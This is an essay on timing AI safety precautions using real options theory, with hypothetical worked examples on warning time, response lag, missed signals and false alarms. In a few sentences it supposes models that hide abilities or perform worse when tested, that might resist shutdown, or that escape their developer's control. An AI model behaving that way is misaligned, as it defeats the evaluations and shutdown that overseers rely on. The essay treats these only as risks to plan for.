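# When to take AI safety precautions: real options reasoning under uncertain warning time

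## The decision and the ideas it needs

Companies that build advanced AI systems have to decide when to pay for protection against dangers that their systems may turn out not to pose. Two companies have made this choice publicly for biological weapons. Suppose a laboratory is training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. It expects that this model or the next may be able to guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus. Strong protections would include filters on biology questions, monitoring of users, and tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run). The laboratory can install these protections now, wait, or promise to install them when tests show that the model has the ability.

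Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, took precautions early. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, which it calls ASL-3, and said that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic later explained that the model had done well enough on tests that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background develop such weapons. A month later, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected coming models to be able to meaningfully help novices create biological threats. OpenAI promised not to release such a model until it was confident that it had dealt with the risk, and it was already putting early versions of the safeguards into weaker models. It refused to wait for a biological incident before deciding how much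 protection was enough.

It is hard to say even now whether the models of mid-2025 warranted all this. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had the internet, and about half also had the leading language models. Four of the 77 people with models finished the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without. The model users did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated that they were about 1.4 times as successful on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have hindered novices or more than doubled their success. The result came out in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had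 to decide, when the company had already released Claude Opus 4.6. By August 2026, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic judged that a newer model could give a malicious actor abilities not available anywhere else.

### Why this is a real options problem

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take a costly and hard-to-reverse action later. A laboratory that has not yet installed its protections may hold one. Here the action is a precaution, any costly step that lowers the chance or size of an AI catastrophe, such as a safeguard, a delay or a law. Economists have a theory of when to use such options. According to an OECD discussion of cost-benefit analysis, the theory changes the usual calculation only when a decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more.

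The biological case has all of them. Nobody knows how much the next model will help a novice, and trials, tests during training and experience with released models will narrow that down. Some of the possible harm is permanent, because no one can recall a pathogen or stolen weights. If the laboratory expected to learn nothing, waiting would only postpone the same decision. Nor would it need to wait if it could undo every mistake without loss, since it could act on its best guess today and correct itself later.

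Precautions can cause permanent losses too, as the OECD points out for policy in general. Engineers can't recover the months they spend on a filter, nor can biologists recover the months they go without a useful tool. But the losses are much more permanent for some precautions than for others. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. After several weeks of rewriting the rules and retraining the filter, it cut those diversions by about 85%. The company says that holding the whole model back until the filter was better would have delayed access for all its users by weeks or months. A laboratory that can relax a protection this quickly has less reason to wait before installing it.

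A decision that someone can put off is a real option only under certain conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms should adopt AI, takes three from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal: a credible right, a bounded downside, and a real decision at the end. Each is hard to meet in the AI case. The right is credible only if the laboratory will still have time to install the protections when it wants them. The decision is real only if bad test results could change what the laboratory does; a company that will release its model whatever the tests show has only a delay, not an option. The bounded downside is the hardest condition to meet. Someone who buys an option on a share can lose only its price, but a laboratory that waits too long may expose other people to losses with no obvious limit.

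### Where the theory came from

The theory began with two independent studies of land uses that cause irreversible losses: Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the simplest version. A planner can develop a tract of land now, or leave it wild and decide again later, when more is known about the benefits of each use. Development is permanent. A planner who decides by replacing the uncertain future benefits with their average, as Fisher says analysts did for generations, undervalues leaving the land wild. The missing amount is the quasi-option value, which is the part of the value of keeping a choice open that comes only from expecting to learn. It exists even if the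 planner is not averse to risk.

Myers (1976) reached a similar idea in finance in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, while trying to explain why companies borrow less than the tax advantages of debt would suggest. Part of a company's worth lies in investments it has not made yet and may never make. Each of these resembles a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price, with the cost of the future investment as the price. In the published version, *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977), Myers called them "real options". His main result was that a firm with risky debt will pass up some worthwhile investments, because too much of the gain would go to its creditors. An option is therefore worth less if its holder will have reasons not to use it, which applies fairly strongly to a laboratory whose investors expect a release.

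Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out that with most business investments, the firm cannot get its money back but can usually delay. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, built a general theory of investment on these two features. Its best-known lesson is that a firm should often wait even when a project looks profitable on average, because by investing it gives up the chance to decide with better information.

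Fisher showed that the environmental and financial versions are formally the same. The ability to postpone and the learning the decision-maker expects each have value only because of the other.

The two versions can nevertheless lead to opposite conclusions about AI. In the land problem, development is permanent, so the prospect of learning more favours leaving the land alone, whereas in the factory problem the spending is permanent, so the same prospect favours keeping the money. Releasing an unprotected model resembles developing the land, and paying for protections resembles building the factory. Anyone who cites "option value" as a reason to delay regulation, or to delay a model, therefore still has to show that the comparison they rely on fits. The answer depends on the size and permanence of each of the two losses, as the calculation in the next section shows.

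### From the first sign to the danger

The textbook models usually let the decision-maker act the moment the news arrives. A laboratory cannot, and the order of events then becomes important:

1. A sign appears. A model in training might, for instance, start to beat specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments.
2. Someone detects it. This takes a well-run test, since a model may show an ability under one way of prompting and hide it under another.
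3. Someone judges it. The high score may reflect real skill, or the model may have memorised similar questions.
4. Engineers build the response and get it working.
5. The danger arrives. The model has reached the danger level, the capability at which serious harm becomes possible without the precaution, and someone is in a position to do that harm.

Warning time (W) is the time from the first usable sign of a danger to the moment it can cause serious harm. Response lag (R) is the time from that same sign to a working precaution, including detection, decision and construction. If a sign sits unread in test results for two months, those months count toward both W and R. Waiting for a sign can prevent the harm only if W is at least R. If there is no usable sign (a missed signal), the laboratory has no warning time, however fast its engineers are.

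Better evidence tends to lengthen the third step. The trial by Hong and colleagues provides close to the best evidence possible, but almost eight months passed between its first laboratory session and its publication. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that in complex systems, the information regulators want may arrive only after intervention has become more costly or less effective. It suggests that policymakers may need to change safety standards based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, rather than wait for the final results. Acting on less evidence shortens R but leads to more false alarms, where the laboratory responds to a danger that is absent.

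Unlike the planner in the land problem, a developer can sometimes delay the fifth step. In 2026 OpenAI announced that, after test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It described how it was testing the model and preparing to release it safely, then released it on September 3 with strengthened protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). As long as the danger lies in what outside users might do, the company can lengthen W to match R by keeping the model in-house until the response is ready. It cannot gain time this way if someone steals the weights, the model does damage inside the company, or a competitor releases something similar.

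### Four choices

A laboratory or government that sees a possible danger ahead can act now, wait, pay for readiness, or slow down in part.

Acting now means taking the full precaution before the evidence is in, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The laboratory may find that it spent resources on a precaution it did not need. Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the protections in that case. By its account, launching the protections early also let it develop, test and refine them before it needed them.

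Waiting requires nothing today and keeps every option open, but a laboratory that only waits gains no practice. It can at least make an if-then commitment, a promise that if an AI system shows capability X, protection Y will be in place, with development or deployment delayed if needed. The trigger is the observable result that obliges the laboratory to begin the promised response. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses an AI that could help a novice build a weapon as its main example. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. He argues that such commitments appeal partly because people who expect the danger soon and people who never expect it can agree on the same promise, since it requires little if the capability does not appear.

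I would not want a reader to take from this that a promise makes the protections arrive any sooner.

 If the laboratory has built nothing when the trigger fires, all the construction still lies ahead, and the promised delay has to cover it.

Readiness is preparation that stops short of the full precaution but reduces the response lag. According to its online policy log, Anthropic (2026) was developing its ASL-3 filters and monitoring in October 2024, seven months before it used them, while its models still ran under the baseline protections. If it had started only when Claude Opus 4's test results came in, it would have had to launch the model without these safeguards or hold it back. Some readiness work takes place outside the model, such as the work in OpenAI's 2026 biodefence plan to help societies detect biological threats sooner.

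A partial slowdown can mean training at a lower pace, releasing to fewer users, or holding back one subject, as Anthropic did with biology in Fable 5. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a developer who learns both by pushing a technology forward and by letting time pass. Slowing down now preserves the option to stop later if the developer learns that the technology is too dangerous, but it delays the benefits and reduces the learning that comes from building. The paper argues that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because stronger systems have caused no significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. The learning supports that judgment better than the absence of harm does, since a gamble with a small chance of disaster usually turns out fine.

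### Who decides

Laboratories, regulators and legislatures all face this decision, but they have different things to gain and lose. A laboratory sees the test results first and can change a release within days. It also bears much of the burden of a precaution, through lost sales and frustrated users, while most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people who never dealt with the laboratory. In a close parallel from environmental economics, *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* finds that private developers invest more than is best for society once environmental costs are counted. We should therefore expect a laboratory weighing its own gains and losses to favour waiting more than the public would.

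A regulator does not lose the sales, but it depends on others for much of its information. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, propose that regulators treat an AI rule as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. This works only if regulators keep monitoring and are willing to reopen their decisions. A legislature can bind every developer, including those that have promised nothing, and Karnofsky expects that voluntary promises alone will not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. But passing a law takes longer than switching on a filter, and a bad law can be hard to repeal. A warning may therefore come early enough for a laboratory to respond but too late for a legislature.

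## Calculating what waiting is worth

A decision-maker can find the value of waiting by comparing the expected loss from acting today with the expected loss from deciding later, including any harm that occurs in the meantime. The following example uses hypothetical numbers and leaves out discounting (counting later losses for less than earlier ones) to keep the arithmetic short.

### A two-period example

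A laboratory can take a precaution today, at a cost of 10, that fully protects against a possible danger. The danger is real with probability 0.3, and if it is real, it does harm of 50 without the precaution. One period from now, a test will show for certain whether the danger is real.

Acting now costs 10 whether or not the danger is real. Never acting costs 0.3 × 50 = 15 on average. If these were the only choices, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor acting now. But suppose the laboratory can wait for the test, and no harm can occur before the result. It then pays for the precaution only if the danger is real, which costs 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, 7 less than acting now.

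This is close to the best case for waiting, because the news is free, perfectly accurate and arrives in time. Waiting is less attractive if 10 of the 50 units of harm would occur during the wait. If the danger is real, the laboratory then suffers 10 and pays another 10 to prevent the remaining 40. The expected cost of waiting rises to 0.3 × (10 + 10) = 6, which is still better than acting now, but only by 4.

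Call the harm during the wait h. Waiting costs 0.3 × (h + 10), which reaches 10 when h is about 23.3. Above that, the laboratory should act now. More generally, if the danger is real with probability p and the precaution costs C, acting now wins when

p × h > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the harm the laboratory expects from waiting, and the right side is the money it expects to waste by acting, since the precaution proves unnecessary with probability 1 − p. In the example, the laboratory compares 0.3 × h with 7.

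The total harm of 50 does not appear in this inequality. That looks wrong at first, since a much larger danger would seem to call for faster action. But if the news is perfect and arrives in time, the laboratory will prevent the later harm whether it acts now or waits, so the size of that harm can't favour either choice. (This holds as long as the harm still to come is larger than the cost of the precaution.)

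The size of the danger affects the calculation through h. Suppose the harm is a single catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, and a real danger has a 3% chance of causing it before the test result arrives. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.3 × (0.03 × 1,000 + 0.97 × 10), or about 11.9, and the laboratory should act now. With a 2% chance, the expected loss is about 8.9, and the laboratory should wait. For large dangers, the decision can therefore depend on a difference of one percentage point in a probability that nobody can measure well.

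### Why learning can be worth 7 when waiting is worth 4

Comparing two laboratories isolates the quasi-option value, which comes only from expecting to learn. Both postpone the decision and face harm of 10 during the wait. The first gets the test result and has an expected cost of 6, as above. The second gets no result. It expects to lose 3 during the wait and a further 0.3 × 40 = 12 afterward without the precaution, so it takes the precaution at a cost of 10, for a total of 13. The test result is therefore worth 13 − 6 = 7.

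We measure the value of waiting against acting now, which costs 10, so the value is 10 − 6 = 4. The gap of 3 between the two figures is the expected harm during the wait. Both postponing laboratories suffer this harm, so it cancels out when we compare them with each other, but a laboratory that acts now avoids it.

| Harm during the wait | Cost of postponing without news | Cost of waiting for news | Gain from waiting over acting now | Quasi-option value |
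|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 30 | 15 | 12 | −2 | 3 |
| 40 | 15 | 15 | −5 | 0 |

When the harm during the wait is 30, the test result is still worth 3, but waiting for it is a mistake. A laboratory can therefore be wrong to wait even if it is right that it will learn something valuable. In the last row, so little harm remains after the wait that the precaution would be barely worth taking, and the test result has no value.

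Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, worked out the general relation between the two measures. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to keep the choice open, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of keeping it open. Fisher was right that the environmental and financial theories rest on the same logic, but their numbers are not interchangeable. The OECD calls the terminology confusing, and a policy analyst who confuses the two measures may report the 7 as the value of waiting, which leaves out the harm.

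### The standard threshold

In most real decisions, news arrives gradually and there is no fixed date for deciding. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved this version of the problem. A firm can pay a fixed cost I, at any time it likes, for a project worth V. The value V moves up and down at random in percentage terms, as share prices do in the standard models of finance. The firm should wait until V reaches

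V* = b/(b − 1) × I

The number b is the root above 1 of the equation

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0

Here σ is the volatility of the project's value (the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes), r is the interest rate, and δ is the payout rate, the share of the project's value that its owner collects each year. A firm doesn't receive this payout while it waits.

While the firm waits, its option is worth aVᵇ for some constant a, so each 1% rise in V raises the option's value by about b percent. The rule follows from two conditions that must hold when the firm invests. First, the option must be worth what the firm gets by using it, so aVᵇ = V − I. Second, both sides of that equation must increase with V at the same rate, so abVᵇ⁻¹ = 1. Otherwise the firm could do better by investing a little earlier or later. Multiplying the second condition by V and substituting the first gives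 b(V − I) = V, which rearranges to the threshold.

In one case from *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4% and the volatility is 20%. Because the two rates are equal, the middle term of the equation is zero, leaving 0.02 × b(b − 1) = 0.04. So b = 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the project is worth exactly its cost today, investing now gains nothing, but the option to invest later is worth a quarter of that cost.

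For a precaution, I is its cost and V is the expected harm it would prevent from now on. The payout is the protection it would provide during the wait. Doubling the payout rate to 8% lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.4 times cost, because waiting now gives up more protection. Raising volatility to 30% instead raises the threshold to about 2.8 times cost.

In the working paper behind the article, McDonald and Siegel (1982) also allowed for a constant chance that the project suddenly becomes worthless, for example because another firm brings out a better product. This has the same effect as a higher interest rate and makes the firm less willing to wait. In the case above, a 4% yearly chance of losing the project lowers the threshold to about 1.6. A firm that loses its project loses only an opportunity. But when a precaution becomes worthless because the catastrophe has already happened,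 people have also been harmed, so the analyst has to include that risk in the payout.

A laboratory should not adopt "twice the cost" as a rule of thumb. McDonald and Siegel assume that the firm knows what the project is worth today, can watch that value change, and can invest as soon as it crosses the threshold. Nobody knows the current expected harm from an AI system that precisely, and safeguards take time to build. A surprising test result could also move the estimate of harm from well below the threshold to far above it, with no chance to act in between.

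### The bad news principle

The idea that only unfavourable news gives waiting its value comes from Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983), a paper about why business investment rises and falls so sharply. In an earlier version, Bernanke (1980) wrote that a firm should make an irreversible investment only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next period's news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. The inequality in the two-period example is the same rule. Favourable news doesn't matter because the firm would be glad to have invested, however good the news is.

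For a precaution, the bad news is that the danger is absent and the money was wasted. Because the absence of danger is good news for everyone else, Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, suggested the name "good news principle" for environmental policy. He imagined a policy that would end a source of pollution at a cost of $2 billion. The pollution does $20 of damage per ton per year today, and in ten years it will do either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Waiting ten years to decide is worth about $87 million more than acting now. When Pindyck widened the possible outcomes to $0 and $40, keeping the average the same, the advantage of waiting grew to $506 million, even though the worst outcome was now worse.

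This result is correct but easy to misapply. It assumes that the average stays the same, so the good outcome must improve by as much as the bad one worsens. Uncertainty about AI need not grow in this balanced way. If researchers discover a new way for a system to cause harm, and nothing else changes, the average gets worse and the expected harm during the wait usually rises. The discovery is a reason to act sooner, even though it makes the future more uncertain.

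Bernanke added that uncertainty does not affect the decision unless the firm expects it to shrink soon. If a laboratory doesn't know whether a much more capable system would resist being shut down, and expects to know no more in a year, that uncertainty gives it no reason to wait the year, though it may still be a reason for worry.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

Spending on a precaution can be irreversible, and so can the harm done without it. Pindyck (1998) weighs the two in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the smoke proves harmless, so this sunk cost favours waiting. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, so a policy that keeps them out has a "sunk benefit", which favours acting now. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both, so it may recommend adopting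 a policy too early or too late.

In the 2001 example, a modest change to either one reversed the decision. When Pindyck cut the rate at which the pollution naturally disappears from 2% to 1% a year, acting now became better than waiting by $162 million. When he restored the original rate but let the government recover 90% of the policy's cost if the damage proved low, acting now was better by $98 million.

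The same thing can happen to the laboratory. Suppose harm of 10 occurs during the wait, so that waiting costs 6. Suppose also that part of the precaution's cost of 10 is a running cost, which the laboratory can stop paying if the test shows no danger. If this running cost is more than about 5.7, acting now is cheaper. Reviewers' salaries, extra computing and the annoyance of blocked questions are mostly running costs, while the cost of delaying a launch is mostly sunk. Acting early is therefore much easier to justify for a filter like Anthropic's than for a delayed launch, even if both would prevent the same harm.

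Climate economists have argued about this balance for decades. With an interest rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%, Pindyck's 1998 model gives the same factor of two as the investment rule. At the assumed current damage of $20 per ton per year, the policy is already worth adopting under an ordinary analysis, which sets the threshold at $16, but under Pindyck's model it is better to wait until the damage reaches $32. But the model doesn't include a tipping point, beyond which damage becomes suddenly worse or impossible to stop.

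Timing matters at least as much as permanence. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through a simple climate version of the problem and finds that waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if learning is slow and tipping points may come soon. AI developers learn faster than climate scientists in some respects, because they can run a new test in an afternoon, but the systems they test also change much faster than the climate.

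### When expecting to learn calls for less caution

Expecting to know more later can be a reason to be less careful now, even though it is a reason for more care in Arrow and Fisher's land problem. In the two-period example, with harm of 10 during the wait and no prospect of news, the laboratory should take the precaution at once, because acting means a loss of 10 and postponing means a loss of 13. Only the prospect of news makes it reasonable to go unprotected for a while.

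Pindyck describes a 1992 climate model in which Kolstad found a similar split. If cutting emissions has no sunk cost, faster learning means society should emit less today, as Arrow and Fisher would expect. If the cost is at least partly sunk, the effect can go either way. Ulph and Ulph's work on global warming in the 1990s narrowed the case for caution further. The permanence of emissions matters today only if society might later receive bad news and want to take back past emissions. If cutting later emissions would be a good enough response, the prospect of learning may justify emitting more now.

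Epstein (1980) showed that, in general, the prospect of better information can push today's decision in either direction, depending on how the benefit of keeping more options open changes as beliefs change. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) linked the direction to people's attitudes to risk. Better information lets future people respond more effectively. This makes them better off on average, which weakens the case for sacrificing something on their behalf today, but better information also makes flexibility more useful, which strengthens it. In a standard family of economic models, the second effect outweighs the first only if relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer, is below one. Economists commonly assume values of one or higher.

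The prospect of learning more can justify delaying a precaution if the laboratory could still act on bad news. If its model sits on its own servers and the safeguards are ready to install, the prospect of a better test next month is a fair reason to wait before installing them. But the laboratory can't take back the model's weights once it has published them, so the same prospect is a reason to hold off publishing.

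### Option value as an argument against early AI laws

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the think tank American Enterprise Institute, applies real options to the complaint that government can't keep up with AI. He treats regulators' authority as an option they can use now or keep until they know more, so a new rule has to be worth more than the flexibility it uses up. Rinehart argues that the best response to a widening gap between technology and law is often to wait. He adds that AI companies already face more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents, as well as consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts.

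The argument for waiting is strong for harms that existing law can repair. If an automated hiring tool discriminates, the people it rejects can sue, and regulators can learn from the cases which rules they need. The harm in the meantime is real but limited, and courts can make the company pay for some of it. A badly written law may also be hard to repeal, so legislators may not be able to fully undo the mistake. They could reduce that problem by giving the law an expiry date, which would weaken the case for waiting.

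For catastrophic harms, the essay doesn't estimate how much harm could occur during the wait or when regulators will have the knowledge they need, though the case for waiting depends on both. On existential risks, Rinehart writes that "detection is more important than prevention". Detection is valuable because without it there is no news to wait for, but in the two-period example that news would be worth nothing if the laboratory could not then take precautions.

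Delaying legislation may also delay the information that governments are waiting for. Governments often learn about AI systems because a law requires developers to test them or report accidents. Such a law costs far less than a ban and makes every later decision better informed, so it is a mistake to treat all early bills as one irreversible investment when comparing acting now with waiting. Gibson and Tang, who also apply real options to AI rules, think policymakers should lean towards caution because the harm could be close to existential.

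A more basic objection is that building AI is itself the irreversible investment, so the option worth protecting is the option not to build. *Technology Speed Limits* treats growth in a technology's scale this way, since developers who learn by building risk irreversibly scaling up something dangerous.

The same kind of arithmetic can support delaying an AI system. Setting the precaution aside, suppose a system would bring benefits of 20 but would also do harm of 50 with probability 0.3. Building it now is worth 20 − 15 = 5 on average. A developer who first waits for a perfect test, and builds only if the system is safe, gets an average of 0.7 × 20 = 14, minus any benefits lost during the wait. Waiting is better as long as the delay destroys less than about 12.9 of the 20. Rinehart and a supporter of a pause can therefore use the same theory and the same probability of danger, and disagree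 only about which step is hard to reverse.

How hard it is to undo building a model depends on the stage. A developer can delete a model that has never left its own computers, though its researchers will still know how they trained it. Publishing the weights is permanent. Switching off a model that millions of people use for their work falls in between, because it is technically easy but politically and commercially difficult. The objection that building is hard to undo is therefore strongest for open release and for systems that might escape their developer's control, and weaker for ordinary training. As a reason to wait, it also depends on delay bringing useful information and on no rival building the system in the meantime.

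### Harms that people discover only through use

Some dangers of AI may not show up until many people use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that this can reverse the usual case for delay. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) had concluded that society might do well to adopt AI slowly, but they assumed that knowledge about its harms comes with time, whether or not anyone uses it. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where wider use is more likely to reveal a harm if there is one.

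To see how the reversal works, suppose that a technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 25 in each. A planner thinks the chance of harm is one half. Adopting the technology for one period loses 2.5 on average, so a planner who expected to learn nothing would refuse it. Now suppose that full adoption in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful. The planner still loses 2.5 on average in that period, but then drops the technology if it is harmful and gains another 10 if it is safe. The second period is worth 5 on average, so the whole plan gains 2.5. A planner this pessimistic should therefore adopt the technology to find out whether it is harmful.

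If adoption is irreversible, this planner should refuse after all, because they couldn't abandon the technology after learning it was harmful. More generally, Gans finds that irreversibility has a mixed effect. Planners who expect the technology to be beneficial should adopt it more slowly when they can learn about it. Some mildly pessimistic planners should adopt a little of it as an experiment.

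Learning by doing seems a reasonable description for job losses or the effects of chatbots on students, since no laboratory can reproduce, for example, how a whole school system will respond. It fits catastrophes poorly. Most of the harm may occur in the first period, so dropping the technology afterwards would prevent little of it. Also, when harm is rare, its absence is weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 30% probability that the danger is real, and a real danger has a 10% chance of showing itself in a year. Under the updating rule that Gans uses, a year without incident should lower the probability only from 30% to about 28%.

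Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a middle course in which a developer can first release a system to a limited number of people. A larger group is more likely to produce useful information. When uncertainty is low, society should release the system to everyone at once. When uncertainty is high, the regulator should set the size of the test, then use the results to approve the system or withdraw it. An unregulated developer would test on too many people and approve too much, because it considers only the harm to itself.

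Guerreiro and colleagues show why a tax equal to the harm, economists' usual remedy for this, fails here. If the tax comes after the damage, a developer who believes its system is safe expects to pay almost nothing, so the tax doesn't restrain that developer. A tax charged in advance would need to correct for the developer's optimism, which the regulator can't observe and which developers would have a reason to misreport. Direct control over testing and release avoids this problem.

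The plan depends on two assumptions that a regulator would need to check for each danger. The first is that a system withdrawn after the test does no further harm. This is roughly true if the developer runs the test on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights. The second is that a limited test can reveal the danger. If one user in a million would try to build a weapon, a trial with 10,000 ordinary users has only about a 1% chance of including such a person. Guerreiro and colleagues also count expert attacks on the system as testing, and for rare misuse these are much more informative than a small release. Controlled trials like the one by Hong and colleagues are also much more informative, and they do not depend on anyone attempting an attack.

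## When early action beats waiting

In the two-period example, the laboratory knew when the test result would arrive and could install the precaution that same day. Real warnings come at unpredictable times, and safeguards take weeks or months to build. A laboratory that waits is therefore betting that its warning time, W, will be at least as long as its response lag, R. The following model calculates how that risk affects the value of waiting. It is original and deliberately simple, and its numbers are hypothetical.

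### The act-now test

The danger is real with probability p. The laboratory can take the precaution today at a cost of c, which removes the harm completely. If it waits for a sign instead, there are three possible outcomes:

- The danger is absent. No sign appears, and waiting costs nothing.
- The danger is real, and W is at least R. The laboratory finishes an emergency response in time and pays c′. This is usually more than c, because engineers have to work in a hurry and the company may have to hold back a product while they do.
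- The danger is real, and W is shorter than R. The response comes too late, and the harm D occurs.

Let F(R) be the probability that the warning is shorter than the lag. A real danger then costs a waiting laboratory (1 − F(R))c′ + F(R)D on average. Multiplying by p gives the expected cost of waiting, so the laboratory should act now when

c < p[(1 − F(R))c′ + F(R)D]

If the emergency response costs the same as the early one, this rearranges to (1 − p)c < pF(R)(D − c), which is the inequality from the two-period example with F(R)(D − c) as the harm during the wait. That harm was fixed in the example, but here the laboratory can reduce it by responding faster.

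Suppose p is 5%, c is 1, c′ is 2 and D is 100, and the warning time is exponentially distributed with an average of 24 months. The danger then has the same chance of arriving in each month after the sign, if it hasn't already. The probability that the warning is shorter than R months is 1 − e^(−R/24).

With a lag of six months, the warning is too short about 22% of the time. If the danger is real, the expected loss from waiting is 0.78 × 2 + 0.22 × 100, or about 23.7. The overall expected loss from waiting is 5% of that, or 1.18, so the laboratory should act now. With a lag of three months, the warning is too short only about 12% of the time and the overall expected loss from waiting is 0.68, so the laboratory should wait. Acting now and waiting have the same expected loss when F(R) is 18.4%, which corresponds to a lag of about 4.9 months.

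Comparing the average warning of 24 months with a six-month response understates the risk of waiting, because a late response costs fifty times as much as an emergency one. Unusually short warnings account for 93% of the cost of waiting. Doubling the cost of the emergency response would add only 0.08 to the cost of waiting, whereas doubling the harm from a late response would add 1.11.

### Missed signals and false alarms

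So far, every real danger has given a sign. Suppose instead that a share m of real dangers give none, perhaps because the laboratory's tests don't cover the relevant ability or because the model performs worse when it is being tested. The expected cost of waiting becomes

p[mD + (1 − m)((1 − F(R))c′ + F(R)D)]

If m is 10%, the cost of waiting at a three-month lag rises from 0.68 to 1.11, which makes acting now better again. The break-even lag falls from 4.9 months to 2.3.

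A missed signal and a late response do the same harm, so the laboratory can add their probabilities. In this example, it should wait only if the total chance of facing a real danger unprotected is below 18.4%. If it would miss more than 18.4% of real dangers, it should act now even if it could respond instantly. In that case, hiring more engineers would not make waiting worthwhile, but better tests might.

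False alarms also raise the cost of waiting. If the trigger fires in a fraction a of cases without the danger, and the laboratory then pays for a full emergency response, waiting costs an extra (1 − p) × a × c′. A false alarm rate of 10% adds 0.19. With that rate, a three-month lag and no missed signals, waiting costs 0.87 in total, so it is still better than acting now. Acting now becomes better once the false alarm rate passes about 17%. The laboratory can reduce the cost of a false alarm by stopping the response if it discovers the mistake partway through.

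In this model, false alarms are a reason to prefer the early precaution, though people often treat them as a reason for less precaution. Without it, the laboratory would make rushed and expensive responses to dangers that aren't there. The early precaution is also unnecessary in 95% of cases, but the test already includes that waste in c.

Even a fairly accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms when real dangers are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 laboratories face a real danger, and the trigger misses 10% of real dangers and gives a false alarm at 10% of the safe laboratories. It goes off at 45 of the 50 laboratories in danger and at 95 of the other 950. About two-thirds of the alarms are false, but the trigger is still useful because an alarm raises the probability of a real danger from 5% to about 32%.

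### What uncertainty about warning time does

If everyone knew the warning would last exactly 24 months, a laboratory with a six-month lag would always respond in time, and waiting would cost 0.10 instead of 1.18. The average warning is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the spread of possible warning times around that average.

The table gives the expected cost of waiting for three amounts of spread. The middle column uses a gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times that cluster around an average.

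| Response lag (months) | Exactly 24 months of warning | Average 24, standard deviation 12 | Average 24, standard deviation 24 (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.18 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.03 |
| 30 | 5.00 | 3.70 | 3.60 |
| 36 | 5.00 | 4.26 | 3.91 |

When the lag is well below 24 months, spread in the warning time makes waiting less attractive because the warning may be too short. The size of this effect depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. With a standard deviation of 12 months, the laboratory could justify waiting with any lag up to about 13 months, compared with 4.9 months under the exponential distribution.

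When the lag is longer than 24 months, spread in the warning time lowers the expected cost of waiting. A laboratory that needs 30 months and knows it will get 24 is certain to be late if it waits, whereas an uncertain warning might turn out to be long enough. This doesn't change the decision in the table, because acting now costs 1 and is still better in both bottom rows. It could change the decision for a less likely danger. If p were 1.2% and the lag 30 months, waiting would cost 1.20 with a certain 24-month warning and 0.86 with an exponential one, so the laboratory should act now in the first case and wait in the second.

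Uncertainty about warning time can favour acting early, which seems to conflict with the standard result in real options theory that uncertainty favours waiting. The standard result concerns uncertainty about a project's value, which a firm can watch before it decides whether to invest. A laboratory can't do the same with warning time, because by the time it learns that the warning was short, it has lost the chance to respond. Anyone who argues for waiting because of uncertainty therefore needs to specify what they are uncertain about.

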